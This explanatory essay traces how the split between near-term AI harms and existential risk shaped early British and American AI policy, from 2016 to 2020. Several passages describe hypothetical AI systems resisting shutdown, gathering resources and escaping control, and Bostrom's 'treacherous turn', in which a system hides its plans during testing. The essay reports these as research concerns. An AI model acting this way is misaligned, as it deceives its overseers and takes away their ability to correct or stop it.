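# How the split between near-term and existential AI concerns shaped early policy

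## What were the near-term and existential concerns about AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or judging whether a borrower will repay. Governments and parliaments wrote their first policy documents about AI between 2016 and 2020, and they adopted researchers' existing distinction between near-term and long-term concerns. Near-term concerns were about harms from AI systems already in use or soon to be, such as bias, loss of privacy, job loss and unclear liability. "Long-term concerns" was the usual label for risks from future, much more capable AI, including the loss of human control over it and, at the extreme, human extinction. Most early documents treated the near-term concerns as matters for policy and the long-term ones as remote.

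### The basic terms

Narrow AI performs one task or a small range of tasks, such as playing chess or steering a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which a 2016 White House report called "General AI", would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed human ability in almost every cognitive field. Nobody had built either in 2016, and few researchers were trying. According to *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018), most of the field had turned to narrow systems after early predictions of human-level machines failed. The minority who still worked on AGI thought it was qualitatively different from building narrow AI. If they were right, a regulator's experience with narrow systems would be a poor guide to regulating general ones.

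Legal liability was one near-term concern. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) pointed out in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, carmakers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths and get no thanks for the ones they prevented. The law has to settle who pays, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

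A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity survives. If someone used an AI system to design a germ that killed fifty million people, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. In *Existential Risks*, he wrote that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not count because it would not permanently ruin humanity's potential. His AI example was a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

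*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a case for treating extinction as a category of its own. It draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only the second prevents all future generations from existing. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there are 10¹⁶ lives still to come. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (a factor of 10⁻⁸) is then worth a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation. This result depends on assumptions that Bostrom states openly, mainly that a life counts the same whenever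 it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. A reader who thinks living people have a stronger claim than people who may never exist can reject the conclusion without disputing anything about AI.

### The work on superintelligence

Concern about existential risk from AI is nearly as old as the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that improve themselves far surpass human intelligence. For decades few AI researchers took up the idea. In 2008–09 the main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on long-term futures. The panel's members were mostly sceptical of an explosion but wanted more research on how to keep complex systems from behaving unexpectedly.

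Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, brought the subject to a new audience. Its central claim was that a superintelligence would be hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of whatever goal it had. Russell and colleagues explained that a system that selects the actions most likely to complete its task will tend to avoid anything that stops it from pursuing the task, including being switched off by its operators. It will also tend to gather resources, information and freedom of action, since these help with almost any task. The system could behave this way without malice, or even a badly chosen goal in the ordinary sense. Bostrom (2014) also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system too weak to get its way might hide its plans until nobody could resist them, so good behaviour during testing would prove little. The Oxford Martin School (2014),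 where Bostrom worked, wrote in its summary of the book on its release that humans have the one advantage of making the first move.

Famous people brought the argument to the public. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told students at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was leaning towards some regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, published his remarks in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's article, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, also quoted a sceptic, the chatbot designer Rollo Carpenter, who expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time".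 It presented jobs as the short-term worry and Musk's existential threat as the longer-term one, a split that policy documents would soon adopt.

The Future of Life Institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), accompanied by a longer agenda of the same name by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January 2015, and the total number of signatories later passed 11,000. Bostrom, Hawking and Musk signed, as did people who were building the technology. These included the three founders of DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who pioneered the neural networks behind the recent advances. Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that Musk gave the institute $10 million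 for a research programme.

The signatories asked for research and did not call for regulation. The short-term half of their research agenda covers labour markets, liability, autonomous weapons and privacy, and includes a proposal from the law professor Ryan Calo for a Federal Robotics Commission. The long-term half is almost entirely technical, covering how to verify, secure and control very capable systems. Even the people who had done most to make loss of control a respectable subject therefore classed law and public policy as "short-term". A civil servant who read the agenda in 2016 would have found many policy questions about cars and jobs, but hardly any about superintelligence.

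### The work on algorithmic harm

The other body of work focused on systems that were already making decisions about people. Its best-known product is *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica on 23 May 2016. *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe that American courts used to predict crime. COMPAS turned the answers to 137 questions about a defendant into risk scores. None of the questions asked about race, but several covered things correlated with race in the United States, such as poverty and joblessness. One of the program's designers conceded that dropping such questions would make it less accurate.

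The reporters obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, for over 7,000 people whom police had arrested there in 2013 or 2014. They then looked at who faced new charges within two years, the test that the program's designers also used. Of the people COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes, 20% did so. Of those it labelled likely to commit a crime of any kind, 61% were arrested again. It made mistakes about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but it more often overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28.0% of black defendants. After adjusting for criminal history, age and gender, the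 reporters still found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score for future crime of any kind.

Northpointe rejected the analysis and defended the accuracy of its test. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a program can be wrong equally often about two groups and still make more of the serious errors about one of them. A 2016 study of a different tool, covering about 35,000 federal convicts, found higher average scores for black people but concluded that bias did not explain the difference. ProPublica also told the story of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower in Wisconsin. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, threw out the deal and gave him two years in state prison. On appeal, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given 18 months in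 the first place without COMPAS.

Academics and lawyers were also studying discrimination and accountability. The researcher Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, cited racial bias in criminal risk scores in a 2016 *New York Times* article and called talk of an existential threat a distraction from such problems. Others worked on detecting discrimination in data, on predictive policing and on privacy. For them, accountability meant that outsiders could examine and test the tools. Northpointe kept its calculations secret, so neither a defendant nor the public could see what drove a score. Two researchers who reviewed 19 American risk tools in 2013 found that, for most of them, only one or two studies had tested whether the tool worked, and its own developers had often run those studies.

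### What would justify government action

The two groups set different standards of proof, and this does more than the difference in subject to explain how governments received them.

Russell and colleagues argued that the probability of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks "need not be high, merely non-negligible", just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The anecdote is a good warning against confident denials, but it doesn't help estimate the probability. Insurance against an unlikely loss is worth buying only if the premium is low, so their argument supports the modest research spending they wanted but not, by itself, a costly restriction on industry. Bostrom asked for more. He argued that societies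 usually learn to manage a danger by living through it a few times, which they can't do with an existential risk, so they must take "decisive preventive action" before any disaster and accept the cost. Signatories of the 2015 letter disagreed about regulation. Musk leaned towards it, while Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told the BBC that it was much too early to think about it.

The researchers on algorithmic harm relied on evidence from systems in use. Critics had to show that a specific program treated specific people unfairly, as ProPublica had done with public records. The proposed remedies were also familiar. In 2014, US Attorney General Eric Holder asked the federal sentencing commission to study risk scores, but it did not. The law professor Christopher Slobogin wanted courts to bar the scores unless both sides could see all the underlying data. People used to this standard of proof could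 find no comparable evidence about superintelligence. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Legislators mostly work to the second standard. They hear from people who have been harmed, then look for a law to amend. Baum noted that researchers with near-term concerns found "a welcome audience in social policy circles", and gave the White House's 2016 events on AI as an example.

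### Why the labels mislead

People used "near-term" and "long-term" to mean several things at once, not just when an issue would arise. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) showed this by comparing published definitions. One writer defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is, so his two terms were not opposites.

The confusion hurt the debate. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superintelligence coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was over whether present work on the problem was important and tractable, which a survey about dates cannot settle. The two camps also overlapped.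 Etzioni had signed the 2015 letter, and Calo, who wrote with Crawford in 2016 about neglected present harms, had commented on the research agenda behind it. Baum and others later proposed ways to reconcile the two sides.

Prunkl and Whittlestone replaced the single distinction with four dimensions, each a spectrum. Two concern time: how advanced the AI is, and how far ahead its effects reach. The other two, certainty and extremity, are closer to motives, since they help explain why a researcher picks one problem over another. One example of a concern is a company's hiring program that learns to mark down women because it was trained on past decisions by managers who favoured men. Another is a very capable AI system that resists its operators' attempts to switch it off and escapes their control.

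| Dimension | Biased hiring tool | AI system that escapes human control |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how advanced is the AI? | Narrow AI of a kind already on sale in 2016 | Far beyond any system of 2016 |
| Impacts: how far ahead do the effects reach? | Immediate for each applicant; possibly decades if many employers use the tool | Possibly permanent, whenever the escape happens |
| Certainty: how well do people understand the problem? | Well; an auditor can measure it | Poorly; the case rests on argument |
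| Extremity: how large is the harm? | Moderate for each person, large when it adds up | Up to human extinction |

The old labels fit the first and third rows but work badly in the second. A hiring tool that shuts a group out of good jobs for a generation is a present-day system with long-term effects, and Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting this kind of problem. An escape could do its damage within days, so calling it "long-term" means forecasting when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. People could accept or reject that forecast without noticing that they had made one. The bottom row also covers a range of cases. Operators might lose control of a system too weak to do much harm, which would be an ordinary accident.

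Deeper disagreements underlie the four dimensions and would remain however the concerns were labelled. Some are moral, such as whether people owe more to those alive now, or to the worst off, than to future generations. Others are factual, above all how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that do not exist yet.

### Timeline of documents, 2016–2020

- September 2016: Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*
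- October 2016: House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*
- October 2016: White House, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*
- February 2017: European Parliament, resolution on *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*
- April 2018: House of Lords AI committee, *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?*
- August 2018: Future of Humanity Institute, *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*
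- December 2018: AI Now Institute, *AI Now Report 2018*
- April 2019: European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*
- May 2019: OECD, *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*
- February 2020: European Commission, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*

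## What did Britain's parliamentary inquiries conclude about catastrophic risk?

Committees of the British House of Commons and House of Lords each examined AI between 2016 and 2018, but neither reached a finding on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The Commons committee quoted a warning about the possibility and questioned a researcher who studied it, but made no recommendation about it. The Lords committee dealt almost entirely with narrow AI, then said that the real risks were mundane. Both gave more space to autonomous weapons, and the Lords also considered how criminals might use AI.

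Select committees ran these inquiries. They are cross-party groups that collect written evidence, question witnesses in public and publish recommendations. The government must reply but can reject them. An outsider can therefore trace an idea from its proposer, through the committee, to what the government did about it.

### The written evidence to the Commons

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry in March 2016. It had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and the government had been unable to produce one. According to the committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the inquiry covered jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and "social, legal and ethical issues". Anyone worried about losing control of AI had to write under the last heading, as did anyone worried about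 driverless cars. The committee received 67 submissions.

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had founded CSER with the astronomer Lord Rees and Jaan Tallinn of Skype, wrote only about the long term in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He retold I. J. Good's half-joking attempt to put a price on an ultra-intelligent machine. Good noted an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times that. But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do harm on that scale instead of good.

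Price argued that nobody knew how far off such a machine was, but that each advance towards it would be very profitable, so people would keep making them. Because the field would keep moving, he thought a single decisive intervention was impractical. He wanted a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to monitor the field and advise on it. He wrote that it should focus "explicitly on long-term issues", to lessen the risk that short-term concerns would always push them aside.

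The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which had convened the 2008–09 panel on long-term futures, and the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC) took a different view in a joint response. They said superintelligent AI was "many decades away", arguing that fifty years of exponential growth in computer hardware had brought no exponential growth in machine intelligence. They thought the danger was AI that was "too dumb rather than too smart", because people would see a program win at the board game Go and credit other programs with an understanding those programs lacked.

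The hardware argument was weaker than it looked, because it extrapolated from decades of older methods just as researchers were suddenly succeeding with newer ones. The two bodies were still concerned about control. They described the science of checking AI systems as still in its infancy, and they wanted Britain to call for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

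### The hearing of 24 May 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee heard its first six witnesses on one day in May. In its *Oral evidence* (2016), MPs raised runaway AI several times, usually by mentioning a film. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened by recalling Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and asked Nick Jennings what was realistic. Jennings, an AI researcher who spoke for a Royal Society working group and had until recently been a government chief scientific adviser, replied that narrow AI was already in everyone's phone but general AI was "an extremely long way away".

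Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, later apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question" of whether AI could get out of control, even in the middle distance. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, answered that people who went too far down "the sci-fi route" would miss what mattered, which was the effect on jobs and growth now. Jennings said nobody in the room would be troubled by this in their lifetime. Stringer pointed out the witnesses weren't ruling it out. Philip Nelson, who chaired the body representing Britain's research councils, replied that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away".

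Nelson assumed that someone would know how to do this. A few questions earlier, another Labour MP, Jim Dowd, had asked how anyone could be sure that a system which keeps learning is learning what its makers intended. Jennings explained that for fixed software, engineers willing to pay for the right tools can prove that a program will do one thing and won't do another. He said that for systems that adapt, this was a problem "we do not really know how to do in its general form". Nelson agreed that it was fundamental. The panel therefore accepted that nobody could guarantee the behaviour of learning systems, but still treated loss of control as something from a film. These positions are compatible only as long as the systems stay too weak to do much damage, so holding both depended on Jennings's forecast.

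Blackwood ended the session by offering to "draw us back from the apocalyptic abyss" and called two more witnesses. One of them, Richard Moyes, ran Article 36, a group that campaigns against weapons that cause unacceptable harm. He told her he had no idea how general AI would develop and that it was in many respects "quite a separate issue" from his own. Blackwood objected that the principles were the same.

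Her point was reasonable, because Moyes's subject was also control. In one case he described, a person picks out an object and the weapon strikes it. In another, the person names a type of object and an area, and the weapon strikes any matching object it finds there. He then imagined a weapon with a broad list of target types that roams a large area for a long time, so the commander who launched it can't predict where it will strike. In some sense, a human is in control in every case, so Article 36 wanted governments to define "meaningful" human control. Moyes avoided the subject of general AI because diplomats in Geneva were already discussing weapons under an existing treaty and had no comparable forum for superintelligence.

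Owen Cotton-Barratt came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. He cited surveys in which the average expert expected an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, but he didn't ask MPs to legislate for it. When Blackwood asked what legislators should be thinking about now, he said it was too early for a definitive answer to many of the long-term questions, and that "as legislators you should not be trying to create one". He said they should instead make sure the rules they were already writing for the next few years' technologies "remain robust to possibly quite radical improvements in capabilities". He argued for starting early because arrangements tend to stick once people have set them up.

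His answer on medical records suggests what this could mean. Matt Warman, a Conservative MP, asked whether AI posed new problems for patient confidentiality. Cotton-Barratt replied that people could now get more information out of limited data, so patients had less privacy even when nobody shared anything extra. A rule that listed the records a hospital may pass on, written with today's software in mind, would protect patients less each year even if nobody broke it. A rule that limited what the recipient may work out from the records should protect them for longer.

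He also suggested that letting machines decide to take lives might cross a "natural bright line", and that a country should think hard before crossing it, even if doing so looked useful in the short term. His other suggestion was that people could keep the important decisions for themselves and leave the small ones to machines, however capable the systems became.

The strength of this modest advice was that an MP could accept it without believing any forecast about AGI. But it was hard to act on, because Cotton-Barratt proposed no legal text and named no existing rule that failed his test. When asked who should draw up the rules on patient data, he said he didn't know. When asked whether Britain needed a council for AI ethics, he said he thought the planned council for data science ethics was probably about right for the time being, and that the question might need revisiting in a few years.

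He was firmer about research. Blackwood asked whether it was too early to study how to verify learning systems. He said it would be for most technologies, since they are easier to study once built, but AI might change so much that research should start early. He added that reasonable people disagreed about whether getting machines to act in line with human interests would be easy or hard. In his view, the government shouldn't assume it would be easy, and could pay for research to find out.

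### What the Commons report kept

The committee published its report on 12 October 2016. Tania Mathias, its interim chair, said in the press notice that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of Star Wars (Wired-Gov, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, 2016). The five members at the approval meeting agreed to all 99 paragraphs. Stringer and Dowd, who had asked the most direct questions about control, were absent, and Blackwood had left the chair in July.

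Existential risk appears in the introduction. The committee explained that general AI did not yet exist and that people disagreed about whether it was possible. It then quoted an article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who had written that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "a mistake, and potentially our worst mistake ever". The committee did not comment on the warning, and none of its eight conclusions and recommendations addresses it.

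The committee returned to research on loss of control ten pages later, under the heading "Verification and validation". It reported that DeepMind was working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", code that would let human overseers repeatedly interrupt an AI system without the system learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. This work addresses the tendency to resist being switched off that Russell and colleagues had described. The committee also mentioned a new paper on AI safety by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

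Verification and validation are ordinary engineering terms for checking that a product meets its specification and does the job people want. The kill switch arguably belongs under that heading, because the methods that make a future system controllable may also make a driverless car safer. But a reader who found it there would take it for quality control. The passage doesn't explain how much harm the switch's inventors thought an uninterruptible system could do.

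The committee quoted Cotton-Barratt in five paragraphs of its chapter on ethics and law. The quotations cover the mystery of how a machine had beaten the best Go player, the need for transparency, health data, Britain's lead in the field and whom to consult, but not his advice to make rules that would still work if AI became radically more capable. The committee was more interested in the prestige of the Oxford and Cambridge centres, including his institute, than in their subject. It cited them as proof that Britain had "intellectual leadership" in thinking about AI, and concluded that the country was well placed to guide others.

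The committee gave autonomous weapons three paragraphs and made no recommendation. It set out Moyes's case that a human should always specify the target, and the government's reply that existing humanitarian law was enough and that British weapons would always be under human control.

The committee listed verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the issues that needed serious attention. It decided that it was "too soon" for sector-wide regulations but that careful scrutiny should begin at once.

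### What became of the standing commission

To provide that scrutiny, the committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. This was the only recommendation with a traceable link to the researchers on existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute had jointly asked for a "Warnock-Style" Commission, a reference to the philosopher Mary Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s.

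The commission model also appealed to people who thought general AI was remote. Jennings had told MPs that Warnock's inquiry, and the fertility regulator that followed it, worked well because they engaged the public early, whereas the promoters of genetically modified crops had not. The think tank Nesta was separately proposing a Machine Intelligence Commission. Because there was so much agreement on having a commission, the committee could adopt the idea without deciding what the commission was mainly for.

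Price had wanted a body that would look explicitly at the long term. The committee proposed a commission to study what "recent and potential developments in AI" meant for society, ethics and the law, with members including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, industry and the public. Superintelligence could fall under "potential developments", or under the commission's proposed duty to advise the government on any regulation needed to set "limits to its progression", a phrase the committee never explained. But the commission would not have been required to look beyond current systems, and it would have had to coordinate closely with a council on data ethics.

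The Turing Institute wrote on 21 October to welcome the plan. The government replied on 16 January 2017 (UK Parliament, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*). According to a Commons report that UK Parliament published in May 2018, the reply was that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the matter. The two chairs of their project, which was about data governance, welcomed the government's response the day after it was sent, in a statement that the Royal Society (2017) published. Their examples were the data-driven technologies in phones, smart meters and toys.

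The two academies reported in June 2017. The Commons committee noted in 2018 that they had restated important principles of data protection but "did not tackle algorithms more generally". The committee also noted that more than two years had passed since its predecessor first called for an oversight body. By then ministers had announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, with £9 million in funding.

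A request for permanent monitoring of superintelligence had thus led, within about 14 months, to a report on managing data. The committee had removed the explicit reference to the long term from its recommendation, leaving it only implied, so the government's response was not a considered rejection of long-term risk. Price had warned that any body without an explicit remit would lose this focus, and in this case the explicit reference was dropped before the body existed.

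### A meeting on safe AI, July 2017

Members of Parliament could hear about extreme risk outside the committee system. On 19 July 2017, the all-party parliamentary groups on future generations and on AI held a meeting on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?" Such groups are informal gatherings of interested members, and the government does not have to respond to them.

Lord Rees chaired the meeting, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. The speakers were Bostrom, Shahar Avin of CSER, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, and Edward Felten, a computer scientist and former White House deputy chief technology officer. They were better suited to the subject than either panel at the Commons hearing. But the meeting produced nothing that ministers had to answer, so it left no official record of the kind a select committee leaves.

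### How the Lords set AGI aside

In 2017 the House of Lords appointed its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses. *AI in the UK*, published on 16 April 2018, was much more detailed than the other inquiry's report.

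CSER submitted evidence again in Beard (2017), *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, prepared with help from four colleagues at the Cambridge centres and one in New Hampshire. Beard began with the benefits of AI and argued that the committee should care about their distribution as well as their size. This was an unexpected opening for a centre on existential risk, though it fits the overlap between the near-term and existential camps. Beard mentioned a separate submission from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a sister organisation in Cambridge, written mainly by its director, Stephen Cave.

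The committee set AGI aside in three places. When defining its terms in paragraph 16, it distinguished general from narrow AI and took narrow AI as its subject. In paragraphs 39 to 48, it discussed fear of AI as a problem of public perception, which films and the press had distorted. The first recommendation from this section, which the UK Government reprinted in its response, begins with the observation that media coverage of AI "occasionally can be sensationalist". In the summary, the committee mentioned superintelligent machines and a world without work, but said the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

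The committee had nine months and a remit running from healthcare to competition, so it was entitled to narrow its subject through its definition. The passage on perception describes what the public believes, which is poor evidence either way about what AI will do, since a worry can be reasonable even if it came from a silly film. The sentence in the summary goes further by ranking the risks. Having chosen to write about narrow AI, the committee had not done the work needed to say how large the risks of any other kind were.

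The AAAI had told the Commons that most AI researchers thought superintelligence was decades away. The Lords committee could fairly have cited this in its defence, but an argument about timing supports only leaving the subject to a later inquiry. A reader of the summary would have thought that the Lords had looked into superintelligence and found little to worry about.

The framing suited the message the committee wanted to send. In UK Parliament's press notice, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, Clement-Jones spoke of a "unique opportunity to shape AI positively for the public's benefit". Ethics was to be a national strength and a boost to the economy, and it would have been awkward to mention extinction alongside that.

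### Malicious use and autonomous weapons

The Lords committee's report has a chapter called "Mitigating the risks of artificial intelligence", with sections on legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons. The sections on misuse and weapons come closer to catastrophic risk than anything else in the report, because both are about people using AI to do harm on purpose, but none of the three is about AI that escapes human control.

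To counter criminal misuse, the committee wanted more research into protecting data from sabotage, since someone who corrupts a system's training data can corrupt its behaviour. It also recommended that universities and research councils fund AI researchers only if they showed how others might misuse their work and what they would do to prevent it. This precaution against future harm did not depend on a forecast about AGI.

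Researchers on existential risk were working on the same problem. In February 2018, members of the Oxford and Cambridge centres and others published a long report on the malicious use of AI. The Commons committee cited it that May in its own report on algorithms, but only in a footnote to a remark about how fast machine learning was spreading.

The Lords were blunter about weapons than the Commons had been. The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon came near that standard, so the government could promise never to build autonomous weapons and still build any weapon it was likely to want. Moyes's roaming weapon, which picks its own targets from a list, would not have counted as autonomous, though it could have met the definitions most other governments used.

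The committee asked the government to align its definition with the one used by the rest of the world, and warned that Britain could otherwise find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory", as Army Technology reported. The ministry declined to change it. The peers recognised that a demanding definition can exclude a problem from consideration. They did something similar with AGI in paragraph 16 of their own report, though they said so openly.

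### The 2018 debate and the 2020 follow-up

The government responded to the Lords committee's report on 28 June 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and the Lords debated the report on 19 November. Clement-Jones opened by praising his committee's members for reaching "such a high degree of unanimity" (Hansard, 2018). Such agreement is easier to reach on a report about narrow AI. Lord Rees, a founder of the field that the report had passed over, also spoke. By then the committee had finished its work and the government had replied, and a debate to "take note" of a report cannot amend it.

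In December 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee, which follows up the work of committees that have closed, published a progress report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*. The complacency it warned against was administrative. According to *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the committee mainly concluded that the government should better coordinate its AI policy and the use of data by national and local government, and should move from deciding what the ethics of AI were to applying them. Ministers' account of progress since 2018 was similarly practical. In a letter, the science minister Amanda Solloway discussed matters such as data trusts, which are arrangements for sharing data under agreed rules.

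Ministers replied to the follow-up in February 2021 in the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Government, 2021). They welcomed the follow-up's positive remarks, accepted that there was "no room for complacency" and said their own AI Council had been giving them much the same message. Peers did not debate the follow-up until 25 May 2022, when Clement-Jones began by discussing the pace of the technology's development since his first inquiry (Hansard, 2022).

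## What did the White House and Congress say about superintelligence?

The Obama White House discussed superintelligence openly in October 2016, including the possibility of human extinction, and concluded that the subject "should have little impact on current policy". But it recommended research on long-term safety and asked officials to watch for signs of AGI. Congress took up AI the next month. By the start of 2021 it had held hearings, created a national security commission and passed a law on AI research, but none of these focused mainly on loss of control.

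### The workshops

The National Science and Technology Council, through which the president's office coordinates science policy, set up a subcommittee on AI in May 2016. One of its chairs was Ed Felten, who spoke at the Westminster meeting on safe AI a year later. The council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes five public workshops that White House officials held with universities and other partners to gather opinions. The workshops began on 24 May, the day the Commons committee questioned its first witnesses, and more than 2,000 people attended them.

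The fourth workshop, in Pittsburgh on 28 June, was about safety and control. One speaker was Dario Amodei, who would later run the AI company Anthropic. He was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper the Commons committee mentioned in its passage on verification. Another was Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, which co-hosted the workshop. He argued that because AI algorithms were so opaque, the best protection was to make a long list of bad outcomes and write tests for each.

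Moore's method suits a program that captions photographs, but it misses any failure that nobody thought to list. Andrew Critch raised a similar problem while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to control very advanced AI. In a submission quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, he granted that building something and seeing what happens is often the fastest way to work, but he thought it was the wrong way to approach a superintelligent machine. He wanted researchers to start on a theory that could predict how such a machine would behave before anyone switched it on.

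### The public responses

The White House also invited written comments and published the 161 it received in its Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A truck driver warned that automation would take his job. One citizen asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*, and another wrote only that he welcomed his new artificial overlords. Huw Price sent in the same story about Keynes that he had told the House of Commons.

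The organisations were further apart on whether superintelligence was a danger than on what the government should do about it.

| Respondent | View of superintelligence | Request to the government |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A serious long-term danger | Encourage technical safety research and cooperation between developers; avoid broad regulation |
| Future of Humanity Institute | A long-term concern that researchers can work on now | Fund safety research; consult the groups that study the risks |
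| OpenAI | Future systems will need to understand and share their users' values | Pay for research early, before serious problems occur |
| AAAI | Most AI researchers are sceptical | Fund a discipline of AI safety engineering; consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions |
| AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Decades away, and may never happen | Help to demystify AI |
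| US Chamber of Commerce | The fear rests on a misunderstanding | Support research into safety and bias; leave standards to existing expert agencies |
| Niskanen Center, a think tank | Speculative | Avoid alarming language; regulate only when harm becomes realistic |

The Chamber of Commerce argued that "hypothetical fears of rogue AI" assumed that machines could become sentient and acquire a will of their own. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, also rejected that picture. He worried that AI systems might "pursue their programmed goals all too well" when those goals differed from what people had intended. A machine could do this without being conscious, so the Chamber's argument addressed the danger shown in films rather than the one researchers had described.

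Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center made a better argument. He pointed out that nobody could quantify the risk of a runaway AI, while the benefits of narrow AI were already visible, and he thought it irresponsible to weigh imagined disasters against real gains. "Fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs," he wrote. But this was not an argument against safety research, and Hagemann himself quoted with approval the Future of Life Institute's view that the answer was to speed it up.

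Although the AAAI was sceptical about superintelligence, its submission called safety research urgent and warned that AI could make decisions faster, and on a larger scale, than people could monitor. It gave the example of high-speed trading, where firms were already in an "arms race" to decide as quickly as possible, and asked the government to consider whether some settings needed limits. The AAAI was more open to rules on this point than MIRI, which feared that superintelligence could cause human extinction but recommended "against broad regulatory interventions" because experts were so uncertain and AI might do so much good.

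None of the seven organisations asked for a law aimed at superintelligence. The White House reported that, across all the comments it received, commenters generally thought broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable. The White House could therefore give the groups worried about superintelligence most of what they wanted without upsetting those who disagreed with them.

### "Little impact on current policy"

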